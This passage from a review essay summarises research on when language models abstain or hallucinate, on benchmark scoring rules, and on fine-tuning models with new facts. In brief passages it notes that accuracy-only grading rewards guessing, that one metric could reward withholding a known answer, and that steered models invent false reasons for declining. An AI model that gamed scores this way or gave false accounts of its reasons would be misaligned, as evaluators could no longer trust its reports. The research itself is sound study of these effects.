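Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, give a different account of what happens in chat models. They studied ten open ones from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model produces each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Nguyen and colleagues collected 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and treated all others as the start of an answer. They then defined the commit-abstain margin for a prompt x:

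Δ(x) = (highest logit of any answer token) − (highest logit of any abstention token).

The model leans towards answering if the margin Δ(x) is zero or more, and towards abstaining if it is negative. For one unanswerable question, the margin in Qwen 3.5 4B was +3.25, which makes the best answer token about 26 times as likely as the best abstention token (e^3.25 ≈ 26). The margin is calculated at the first token of the reply, but its sign matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

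The questions came from three test sets, each of which includes some unanswerable questions. In the first, the answer to these questions doesn't exist, for instance because they are about the future. In the second, the model gets a passage that doesn't contain the answer. In the third, the model has to combine several documents, and one it needs is missing. The margin was usually lower on unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models could often distinguish them from answerable ones. But on 27% of the unanswerable questions, the margin still favoured answering. That share ranged from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

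To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues split the margin into parts. Each attention head and each MLP (a block of neurons that processes one token at a time) adds its output to the same running list, so the margin is a sum:

Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_K(x),

where v_k(x) is the contribution of component k and κ(x) collects a few leftover terms. They then looked for the components that matter most:

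1. Put a dial from 0 to 1 on the output of every component. Leave the model's weights alone and adjust only the dials, to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Repeat this with an added pressure to turn every dial up. Components whose dials stay down anyway are "abstention-promoting".
3. Repeat it with a pressure to turn every dial down. Components whose dials stay up are "commitment-promoting".

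A median of 5.2% of components were labelled as promoting either commitment or abstention, and Nguyen and colleagues call these the Commit-Abstain Circuit. The components that promote commitment tend to come earlier in the network. Even on questions where the model eventually abstained, the margin built up towards answering through roughly the first 80% of the layers and only then turned sharply negative. When the model wrongly answered, the late correction was too small to cancel the earlier build-up.

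The results of amplifying the components partly supported this. Making the components that promote abstention up to three times stronger cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from about 30% to 20%, but it also raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32% to about 42%. Even with these components at 1,000 times their normal strength, the models still answered some unanswerable questions. By contrast, strongly amplifying the components that promote commitment almost eliminated abstention on answerable questions.

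However, removing the commitment-promoting components made the models switch from abstaining to answering much more often (31.7%) than the other way round (3.4%), which is the opposite of what the label suggests. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components carry much of the information that distinguishes answerable questions from unanswerable ones. That is plausible, and it fits how the labels are defined, since they depend on how a component's contribution differs between the two kinds of question, not on whether it favours answering. But it means that the circuit doesn't simply divide into components that promote answering and components that promote abstaining.

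Nguyen and colleagues used the circuit to decide when a system should abstain. They trained a small separate network to take the contributions of the circuit's components, usually a few dozen numbers, and estimate whether the question was answerable. The system abstained if the estimate was too low. This policy made the right choice 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than following the sign of the margin. Abstention on answerable questions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The gain was smaller, averaging 6.9 points, on two test sets that the policy hadn't trained on. A much simpler linear classifier achieved 10.6 points of the original 12.2-point gain, which suggests that the information is easy to extract from the components and that adding them into one margin loses some of it.

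The policy learned to predict whether a question has an answer, which isn't the same as whether the model knows the answer. This is an important limitation for someone who has fine-tuned a model on new facts. Nobody has tested whether the policy would allow an answer about Venstrand's hurdy-gurdy and block a guess about another invented musician.

### Do different reasons for abstaining share a mechanism?

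None of Nguyen and colleagues' three test sets focuses on unfamiliar names. Their results apply to a question about Venstrand only if a model abstains in much the same way whatever the reason.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, looked in three open chat models for a direction shared by three kinds of unanswerable question: questions about passages that lack the answer, maths problems with no solution, and questions with false premises. For each kind, they subtracted the model's average internal activity on answerable questions from its average on unanswerable ones. They then extracted the component that the three resulting directions had most in common. This method produces a component even when the directions are unrelated, so the important test was steering, which means adding the shared direction to the model's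 internal activity. Steering made the models abstain on 88% to 93% of ordinary trivia questions that they had previously answered, although no trivia questions were used to compute the direction.

When steered models were asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra), Llama 3.1 replied that there was no record of any such person, and Gemma 3 replied that it was a trick question and that neither man had any children. Steering kept the models from giving the answer, and they generated false reasons for not giving it. An abstention can therefore contain a hallucination, which is one more reason not to trust a model's explanation of why it abstained.

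Itai and colleagues found less overlap. They computed one direction from questions about fictional entities and another from ambiguous questions, mainly in Qwen3-4B. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.163, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. Random directions in this model have similarities within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is real but small. Under 3% of one direction's squared length lies along the other (0.163² ≈ 0.027). Nevertheless, subtracting the ambiguity direction also made the model abstain less on fictional entities. The fictional-entity direction was no closer to the ambiguity direction than to the direction for safety refusals, with which its similarity was 0.190. Subtracting the safety direction led the model to invent an actress for a film character, where it had previously abstained.

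These results are compatible if a model detects different problems with a question in separate ways but has a shared way of starting a reply that declines it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* supports this. It analysed a direction for declining questions and found several features related to style and tone, but only one that produced the reply's opening token and so carried the direction's effect on behaviour. A small shared component could therefore have a large effect by supplying the first word of an apology. Nguyen and colleagues also measured the first token, so their late correction may well apply to unfamiliar names. Their results are less informative about how a model detects that a name is unfamiliar.

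### Is the default to abstain or to answer?

Lindsey and colleagues describe a model that declines unless it recognizes something. Nguyen and colleagues describe models that start towards an answer and sometimes fail to stop. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they use different evidence for what happens first or by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the chat format activates the "can't answer" features, but the features for naming a sport are active at the same time. In the open models, a push towards answering appears in earlier layers, but a model could begin assembling an answer there and still decline whenever it recognizes nothing.

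The open models' errors don't lean strongly towards answering either. Judged by the sign of the margin, they answered 27% of the unanswerable questions and declined 32% of the answerable ones, so the first figure alone is not enough to conclude that answering is their default.

Some chat models, however, answer almost everything. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) studied four Polish chat models called Bielik, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. He asked them in Polish to identify 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones. A classifier based on the models' internal activity separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every size. It separated famous names from obscure real ones equally well, so it wasn't just detecting that invented names look odd. Yet in 2,520 replies the models declined only twice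 and hedged once.

The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged abstention but didn't prevent it. Brzezinka gave the same prompts to Gemma-4-12B, a Google model of similar size to the largest Bielik, and it declined in all five attempts for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. The difference between the models probably comes from how their developers trained them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion. The models it studies answer by default, and it attributes the choice of default to training after pretraining. Its search found no feature that marks an invented answer.

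*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) gives another example of a model detecting unfamiliar names without abstaining. It found a direction that perfectly separated questions about fake places, such as the capital of "Norlandia", from questions about real ones, but this direction made tokens that begin a refusal less likely. Most of the activity at that point in the network went into repeating the start of the fake name. To abstain, a model therefore needs both a signal that a name is unfamiliar and something that connects that signal to the right kind of reply.

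Base models probably guess by default, and whether a chat model does so probably depends on how thoroughly later training has taught it to respond to unfamiliar names with "I don't know". The comparison of Bielik with Gemma is suggestive, but the models differ in much besides their abstention training, and a smaller Gemma 4 model did not consistently decline to answer about a single athlete. Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment was better controlled because it changed only the labels in the fine-tuning data, but they didn't examine the model's internal activity. Nobody seems to have varied only the abstention training of one base model and checked whether a circuit like Claude's appears.

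### Recognizing a name without knowing the facts

A model that abstains only on unfamiliar names will still hallucinate about familiar ones. In Brzezinka's results, the smallest Bielik model distinguished famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but a strict grader rejected at least one of its five answers about every famous athlete. The 11-billion-parameter model passed on all five answers for 19 of the 42 famous athletes. A more lenient grader, which overlooked omissions and truncated answers, raised the count from 0 to 6 for the smallest model and from 19 to 33 for the 11-billion-parameter model. A typical error was to identify an athlete correctly and then add a championship that the athlete never won.

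Gemma-4-12B had the same problem, although it was much more likely to abstain. It passed the strict test for only 7 of the famous athletes and consistently declined to discuss another 7. For each of the other 28, at least one of its five replies failed the strict grader. Many of these athletes are famous mainly in Poland, so their names may have been just familiar enough to switch off abstention, as Karpathy's was for Claude.

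Models have some internal information about whether a particular answer will be right, but it is weaker. Ferrando and colleagues searched for a feature that differed between right and wrong answers when a Gemma chat model answered a question. The best one reached an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. Brzezinka tried to separate right from wrong answers about famous athletes and got inconsistent results, in some cases no better than with shuffled labels.

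If fine-tuning did make Orla Venstrand's name familiar, which would need separate evidence, the model might also start answering questions that her biography doesn't cover. For example, it could name a town as her birthplace even though the biography doesn't include one.

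## How is good and bad abstention measured?

If a chat model answers more questions after training on Orla Venstrand's biography, it may be recalling more or only guessing more. To tell which, a tester has to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and find out whether the model could have answered the questions it abstained on.

Suppose a model gets N questions. It answers C correctly and W wrongly, and abstains on A. If it had answered those A questions too, it would have got U of them right. Four rates follow from these counts:

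| Measure | Formula | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C / N | Treats "I don't know" and a wrong answer alike |
| Abstention rate | A / N | Ignores whether the model knew the answer |
| Error rate among attempted answers | W / (C + W) | A model that answers one easy question and abstains on the rest gets a perfect 0% |
| Unwarranted abstention rate | U / (C + U) | A model that never abstains gets a perfect 0% |

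In the last formula, C + U is the number of questions the model could have answered correctly. A model that always abstains makes no errors, and one that always answers never abstains wrongly, so a developer can improve either of the last two rates just by making the model abstain more or less often.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Many tests report only accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model maximizes its expected accuracy by never abstaining, because a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero. Nine of the ten widely used tests they checked gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies from 1 to 10, but its rubric may rate "I don't know" lower than a fair reply that contains a hallucination.

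They argue that adding more hallucination tests won't solve this. If two models know the same things and one of them guesses whenever it is unsure, the guesser will still rank higher on the main leaderboards. They would rather change how the main tests score answers. The instructions would state a confidence threshold t, and a correct answer would earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then scores, on average,

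p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points by answering. Multiplying this by 1 − t gives p − t, so answering pays only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models take the same 100-question test with t = 0.75:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 60 |
| Wrong | 30 | 5 |
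| Abstained | 0 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| Error rate among attempted answers | 30% | 8% |
| Score at t = 0.75 | 70 − 3 × 30 = −20 | 60 − 3 × 5 = 45 |

Model A wins on accuracy but loses badly under the new rule, scoring below even a model that abstains on all 100 questions and gets 0. This result depends on t. If the penalty for a wrong answer were less than 0.4 points, which corresponds to a threshold below about 29%, Model A would come out ahead again.

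Suppose the tester makes Model B answer the 35 questions it declined, and it gets 10 right. Its unwarranted abstention rate is 10/70, or 14%. But answering all 35 would have earned 10 points and lost 75 points, so unless Model B could tell which 10 it would get right, abstaining was the better choice. A model with imperfect knowledge of its own abilities has to accept some unwarranted abstention to avoid errors.

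This is why Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold. A single model can then adjust to do well at every threshold, which they call behavioral calibration. If the threshold isn't stated, two models may differ only in how cautious their developers made them. Some older versions of the American SAT also took off points for wrong answers and told students about the penalty.

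The mathematics is sound, but it describes a model that maximizes its test score. The claim that leaderboards are the main reason real models guess is about how developers respond to incentives, and the paper supports it with arguments rather than experiments.

The original Humanity's Last Exam was one of the nine tests that gave no credit for abstaining. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, now has a multiple-choice version with an option to decline.

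### SimpleQA

SimpleQA, a test from 2024, consists of short factual questions, each with one checkable answer. Each reply counts as correct, incorrect or not attempted. PreciseWikiQA works the same way but draws its questions from Wikipedia, which is probably in most models' training data.

SimpleQA combines accuracy with the share of attempted answers that are right. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* gives the formula for this F-score as

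F = 2c / (2 − r),

where c is accuracy and r is the abstention rate. Model A scores 0.70 and Model B scores 0.73, so the F-score slightly favours the model that abstains.

However, the F-score still encourages a lot of guessing. One more guess, with probability p of being right, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F whenever p is greater than F/2. A model with an F-score of 0.7 therefore gains by giving any answer that has more than a 35% chance of being right. For a model with a score of 0.2, the threshold is 10%, so the F-score encourages more guessing in weaker models.

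### AA-Omniscience and the latest scores

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test built at Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers directly. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers used leading models' results to keep the test difficult. One question, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given".

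The model has no search tools, and the prompt tells it that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then grades its replies. The main score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions,

with partially correct answers and abstentions counting as zero. This is the same as Kalai's rule with t = 0.5, at which a wrong answer costs 1 point, except that the prompt doesn't state the threshold. A model could reasonably take the instruction to mean that it should be 90% sure, and it would then lose points for being too careful.

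When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the best accuracy at 39%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku's accuracy was only 16%. But Haiku scored higher on the test, at roughly −6 against GPT-5's −10, because it abstained much more often when it couldn't answer correctly.

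Scores are now far higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience on October 27, 2026, replacing questions that had become too easy and fixing ambiguous ones. Claude Opus 5.5 led that day with a score of 48, even though the new version lowered scores by 2 points on average. In early December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 67 and 79% accuracy (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*). Each model answers the current version's 3,000 private questions once (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*).

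The leaderboard also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that weren't fully correct, including abstentions. Fable 5.2 failed to answer 21% of questions correctly, and its accuracy and score imply that it answered about 12% wrongly, so its hallucination rate is about 57% (12/21). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives similar rates for two OpenAI models on November 17: 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was second to Fable in accuracy, and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Kalai and two other OpenAI researchers co-wrote the argument against rewarding guesses more than a year earlier, but these models still guess more often than not when they can't give the right answer.

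Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%. Carbon also ranked first on AA-Omniscience when it launched in late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), so it didn't achieve its low rate by abstaining on everything. LFM3-1.7B has the next lowest rate, 8%, but its name indicates that it has only 1.7 billion parameters. A model that small can't answer many questions this hard correctly, so it presumably abstains on most of them.

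The hallucination rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly and 12 wrongly, and abstains on 9. If it then correctly answers one of those 9, its hallucination rate rises from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%). This affects the company's overall Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination a weight of 5%. The extra correct answer would add 0.1 points for accuracy but subtract about 0.14 for hallucination, so at this level of accuracy a model scores slightly higher if it withholds an answer it knows.

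Still, the index gives developers a reason to reduce guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's rise on an earlier version of the index partly to fewer hallucinations. AA-Omniscience doesn't measure unwarranted abstention, because it never makes a model answer the questions it declined. Gemini's 4% shows that it rarely guesses wrongly, but not how many of the declined questions it could have answered correctly.

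### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets to test whether models abstain when they should. The datasets include questions that have unknown answers, lack details, contain false premises, are subjective or rest on outdated information. None of the 20 models it tested in 2025 did consistently well, and larger models were hardly better. Further training in reasoning, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before replying, made abstention 24% worse on average, even in maths and science.

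*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to identify the unsolvable ones in their answers. Similarly, the Bielik models could distinguish invented athletes from famous ones but still described both.

Many of AbstentionBench's questions would be unanswerable even for a model that knew everything, because the questions themselves are flawed. A model can learn to spot false premises and still make up which instrument a musician plays when it doesn't know the musician. AbstentionBench's results also predate the current frontier models, so they are weak evidence of how those models behave.

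### Separating skill from caution

A model that abstains more may be no better at choosing when to abstain. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* tries to measure only how well a model chooses, with a Refusal Index. The index is the Spearman's rank correlation between how likely the model is to abstain on each question and how likely it is to get that question wrong. It is 1 if both likelihoods rank the questions in the same order and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

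A single reply doesn't reveal how likely the model was to abstain, so the researchers estimate the index by asking twice, the second time requiring answers to the questions that the model declined. They then:

1. Sort all the questions into four groups, by whether the model abstained at first and whether its eventual answer was right.
2. Assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the tendency to abstain and one for the tendency to err, which together follow a bell-shaped distribution, and find the correlation ρ between the scores that best fits the size of the four groups.
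3. Convert it to a rank correlation, (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

For Model B, the four groups contain 60, 5, 10 and 25 questions, which gives an index of about 0.86. Five real open models scored much lower on PreciseWikiQA, between 0.36 and 0.54.

The researchers also gave five open models four system prompts, ranging from bold to cautious. Across the prompts, accuracy typically varied by 31% of its average and the F-score by 22%, but the Refusal Index varied by only 9%. Telling a model to be careful made it abstain more without making it much better at choosing when to abstain. Among 16 models from 2024 and 2025, accuracy explained only about a quarter of the differences in the index. Claude models and most Qwen models scored higher on the index than their accuracy predicted, while Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 models scored lower.

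The Refusal Index ranks models less consistently than plain accuracy does. Across eight test settings, agreement between the rankings was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.87 for accuracy. The index scored higher only after the effects of accuracy and abstention rate were statistically removed. That comparison is fair if only skill at abstaining matters, but a small difference in the index between two models probably means little.

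### Deciding what the model knew

The unwarranted abstention rate depends heavily on how a tester finds U, the number of declined questions that the model could have answered correctly. Making the model answer each declined question once takes little compute, but it counts lucky guesses as knowledge and misses facts that the model gets right only some of the time. Sampling many answers to each question shows how often the model answers correctly, but the tester then has to decide how many must be right for the question to count toward U.

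Take Model B's 35 abstentions again. Suppose that when the tester makes it answer each question many times, it always gets 4 right, gets 12 right half the time, and never gets the other 19 right. Suppose also that 8 of those 19 answers come out reliably if the tester gives the model a sentence to complete instead of a chat question. If the 60 questions that Model B answered correctly count as known throughout, and the 5 it got wrong don't, the results are:

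| The model knows an answer if it gets it right… | Known but declined | Unwarranted abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| every time, as a chat question | 4 | 4/64 = 6% |
| on one forced attempt | about 10 | 10/70 = 14% |
| every time, in at least one request form | 12 | 12/72 = 17% |
| at least once in many attempts at the chat question | 16 | 16/76 = 21% |

The rate more than triples across the rows, even though the model's behaviour is the same in each. The standard in the last row is the most doubtful, because a model given enough attempts will eventually guess correctly by luck.

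For a model fine-tuned on new facts, the form of the request may matter more than the number of samples. Jang and colleagues' statements-only model had stored its capitals but couldn't produce them when asked in an unfamiliar form. If a chat model had stored facts this way, it would give wrong answers when forced to answer the chat question, and a tester would conclude that its abstentions were warranted. To discover that the model had stored the facts, the tester would have to give it a sentence to complete.

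A model can also complete a sentence correctly by guessing. With invented facts, testers can check for this by giving the same prompts to the model before fine-tuning. If it almost never says "hurdy-gurdy" before fine-tuning but reliably does afterwards, it is probably not guessing, and a chat reply of "I don't know" counts as unwarranted.

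## How well does fine-tuning teach a model new facts?

Fine-tuning easily gets a chat model to reproduce a sentence it was trained on, such as "Orla Venstrand plays the hurdy-gurdy", when given the opening words. If the training data are suitable, the model can also answer a direct question about which instrument she plays. But models often fail when they have to reason with facts they learned this way, for example to work out that her instrument has a crank.

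### Memorizing a text without learning its facts

*FictionalQA* measured copying and learning separately. To test for copying, the researchers gave a model the start of a training document and checked whether it produced the last 50 tokens exactly. To test for learning, they asked questions about the documents' invented events. They mixed 5% fictional documents with 95% ordinary web text because, at 50% or 100% fictional, the models seemed to memorize the wording without learning anything they could apply elsewhere.

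The models also learned less from compact lists of facts than from news stories, blog posts and encyclopedia entries about the same events, even though the lists stated the facts most directly. One possible reason is that the lists had less varied wording. Another is that they made up a smaller dataset, so the models went through them more often and had more chance to memorize them.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) had earlier studied why variety matters in *Physics of Language Models*, using small models and invented biographies. According to a university's summary of a talk on this work (MBZUAI, *Physics of Language Models*, 2023), a model could predict every word of the biographies correctly and still not learn from fine-tuning to answer questions like "What is this person's birthday?" Rewriting each biography several times before training fixed the problem.

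Allen-Zhu and Li then used simple classifiers to look for the facts in the models' internal activity. A model could answer questions about a fact if it had encoded the fact at the person's name, but not if it had spread the fact over other words in the biography. This makes sense because a model that always sees the birthday after the same sentence can learn to predict the date from that sentence, which is missing from a question that contains only the name. If the surrounding words keep changing, the name is the only reliable clue to the date.

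### How far rewording can go

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, had an open model with 7 billion parameters rewrite 200 Wikipedia passages up to 3,200 times each. They used seven fixed prompts, such as one asking for an explanation in the style of a teacher and another asking for a discussion between two readers. The rewrites totaled 120 million tokens, about 4,000 times the length of the original passages. Training the same model on this text raised its accuracy on questions about the passages from 31.3% to 91.3%, without the passages in the prompt. Before this training, the model scored 91.4% when the prompt included the right passage.

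Most of this gain came from the amount of rewording, since the same quantity of plain paraphrases reached 86.9%. Repetitive rewordings helped much less. A rival method, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the data, stopped improving at 74.2%, and its output was far less varied.

Even extensive rewording may not always make fine-tuning as good as reading. The model could already answer nearly a third of the questions, so training may have partly strengthened old knowledge. Results were also much weaker for long stories, where 455 million tokens of rewritten text raised another model's score on four-option questions from 39.3% to only 57.0%. Random guessing would get 25%.

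Training once on a one-page biography of Venstrand, without rewording it, is close to the worst way to teach a model the facts it contains, because the text lacks variety. Synthetic document fine-tuning provides variety from the start by training the model on many generated documents that all assume a chosen claim is true.

### Why questions and answers beat articles

After Zhao and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on Wikipedia articles, it answered questions about them with only 11% accuracy, but the same model learned writing styles very well. They trained copies of it to reply in ten tones, such as sarcastic or melancholic, and another model matched the replies to the correct tones 96.3% of the time. The usual explanation is that fine-tuning can teach style but not knowledge. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the results differed because the Wikipedia articles contained far more to learn,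 much of it numerical, and because the model was trained on articles but tested with questions.

They therefore trained and tested models with many combinations of these factors:

| What they varied | Options |
|---|---|
| Number of facts | 20, 200 or 4,000 |
| Kind of fact | Numerical, categorical or emotional |
| Subject | A real entity, a fictional entity or a persona for the model to adopt |
| Training format | Question-answer pairs, longer conversations, role-play, Wikipedia-style articles or reasoning problems |
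| Test | Direct, conversational or role-play questions, filling a gap in an article, finishing an article's sentence, or a reasoning problem |

They trained nearly 700 models (copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash) and gave each one six tests, for a total of about 4,000 experiments. Each fact had about 10,000 characters of training text, whatever the format. They kept only test questions that the model answered correctly five times out of five when the information was in its prompt, so a wrong answer after fine-tuning was unlikely to mean that the question was too hard.

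Models generally did best when the test resembled their training data. But models trained on question-answer pairs also did well on most other tests, and they even completed Wikipedia-style articles better than models trained on articles. Training on articles gave no similar advantage on questions. Zhao and colleagues could not fully explain this, since they had equalized the amount of information in each format. Allen-Zhu and Li's result suggests an explanation. A short question-answer pair puts the fact right beside the name, while an article may surround the fact with a lot of other text that helps to predict it.

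Numbers were harder to learn than categories such as places or professions, especially from articles, but the models usually got the order of magnitude right. When one model had to fill in how many people had donated to an invented legal campaign, it wrote 912 instead of 578. Training had apparently taught it roughly what the answer should look like, which is enough to produce a plausible hallucination.

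Accuracy also fell as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000, even though Zhao and colleagues increased the training data and the number of passes through it. The Wikipedia experiment thus combined several disadvantages, since there were many facts, many of them were numbers, they were presented in articles, and the test used a different format.

Whether the subject was real, fictional or a persona made no significant difference. This suggests that experiments on people like Venstrand can stand in for experiments on real but unfamiliar people. The evidence on personas is narrower, because Zhao and colleagues taught those only through role-play.

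These experiments used fairly small datasets and an old model family, so the exact scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. The comparison of formats is more likely to carry over. Whether a model retrieves a new fact can depend on the forms of request it learned earlier as well as on the format of the fact, as Jang and colleagues found with their invented capitals.

### Turning documents into chat data

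If question-answer data work better, someone who has only documents can convert them. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Instruct*, do this in six steps, mostly with the help of a language model:

1. List the people, companies and other entities in each document.
2. Extract every fact about each entity, then search again for facts missed the first time.
3. Rewrite each fact so that it names the entity and makes sense alone.
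4. Remove duplicates.
5. Paraphrase each remaining fact several times.
6. Put each paraphrase into the chat format, as the reply to a template request such as "Tell me a fact about" the entity.

They tested this on three sets of open-ended questions. "Companies" covers 23 invented firms, with product catalogues and financial reports. PopQA asks about obscure Wikipedia topics, and MultiHop-RAG has questions that require combining several news articles. The scores below are percentages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chat model:

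| Training | Companies | PopQA | MultiHop-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 13.2 | 22.4 |
| Original documents | 4.2 | 40.5 | 45.0 |
| 100 rewordings of each document | 17.7 | 49.2 | 41.2 |
| Generated texts about how entities relate | 53.5 | 73.4 | 50.6 |
| Knowledge-Instruct | 81.8 | 76.8 | 56.5 |

Training on the original documents taught the model almost nothing about the invented companies but helped a good deal on PopQA, whose facts were probably in the pretraining data. A method that seems to teach facts about obscure real people may therefore work badly for completely new facts.

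Knowledge-Instruct's score on the Companies dataset rose as Ovadia and colleagues added paraphrases, but levelled off at around three paraphrases. Tang and colleagues used thousands of rewordings. The difference suggests that a suitable format can replace a lot of repetition, although the two studies used different datasets and models.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of format, however. The models in the middle three rows were trained on documents and then instruction-tuned in a separate round, while Knowledge-Instruct mixed the new facts with general chat data in a single round. The order matters, because the model in the fourth row did better on Companies before its instruction tuning than after it. Turning it back into a chat model evidently made some of the facts it had learned harder to retrieve.

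The grader accepted only fully correct replies, so the scores don't separate wrong answers from abstentions. Ovadia and colleagues report that their method damaged other abilities, such as arithmetic, less than training on documents did.

### Traces of a fact speed up learning

Models also learn obscure facts and invented facts at different speeds. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the catalogue numbers of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia (a loss of coordination). Before training, they asked the model for each number 50 times with random sampling. If at least one answer was correct, they counted the model as having latent knowledge of that fact.

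Training then ran for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. The model took 2.9 epochs on average to learn facts it had latent knowledge of, and 11.4 to learn the others. Among the facts it had latent knowledge of, those it had got right in at least 10% of the samples took only about one epoch. By the end, the model had learned 98.4% of the facts it had latent knowledge of and 69.7% of the others.

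Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi counted a fact as learned as soon as the model got it right, so these totals may include facts it later forgot. One correct answer in 50 could also be luck, though a seven-digit number is hard to guess.

The model learned little about terms it hadn't trained on. In a similar experiment with gene terms, it began giving the right number for 5.8% of 379 terms left out of training. The numbers are essentially arbitrary, so it couldn't have inferred them from the training data. It succeeded more often where it had latent knowledge, so fine-tuning probably brought out facts already in its weights.

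An invented musician has no such traces, so by this measure the facts about Venstrand should be among the slowest to learn. A short training run that can teach a model about an obscure real musician may not be long enough to teach it about her.

### Answering questions but failing to reason

In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) distinguish four basic tasks: retrieving a fact, classifying it (is this person's birth year even?), comparing it with another (who was born first?) and searching in reverse (who was born on this date?).

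In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described a well-known weakness called the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". For example, a model could learn that Orla Venstrand composed a certain waltz and still be unable to name the waltz's composer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites later research in which models handled reversals much better when the fact was in the prompt than when they had learned it by fine-tuning.

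Combining two facts is also difficult. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four chat models, including GPT-4o, facts about invented characters. One fact might be that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born.

Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. For 450 of the pairs of facts, the training data included the combined question, answered both with and without written reasoning. Balesni and colleagues held out the combined questions for another 243 pairs as a test. The models learned the single facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps first. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

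The models could sometimes combine facts without written reasoning when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. They also had some success when only one fact was new. For instance, Llama 3 8B learned that an invented woman's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to identify who created that language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the older ones about 65% of the time, but combined them correctly in only about 20% of cases. The question about whether Venstrand's instrument has a crank also combines a new fact with an older one, so a model that can recall both would probably still often get it wrong without written reasoning.

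Balesni and colleagues suggest that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to output Hay in a form that may not work as the input for looking up Hay's birthplace. They call this speculation, but they did test another explanation, that the network might store the two facts in the wrong order, with the birthplace in earlier layers than the marriage. Training the marriages into the early layers and the birthplaces into later ones didn't help.

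In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) also suspected that the facts were in the wrong layers. They fine-tuned six small open models on biomedical and academic facts. The models then answered at least 97% of direct questions correctly, but only 5% to 18% of questions that chained two facts.

While a model processed a chained question, the researchers copied its internal activity for the entity's name from one layer into another. With the best choice of layers, this raised accuracy to between 18% and 54%. Copying from early or late layers into middle ones helped most. Copying adds no information about the fact, so the model must have stored the fact somewhere that its reasoning didn't reach. Activity from an unrelated fact helped much less. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy was 12% without copying,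 19% with the unrelated activity and 50% with the right activity. The accuracies with copying are upper limits, because the researchers chose the layers by checking which ones gave correct answers.

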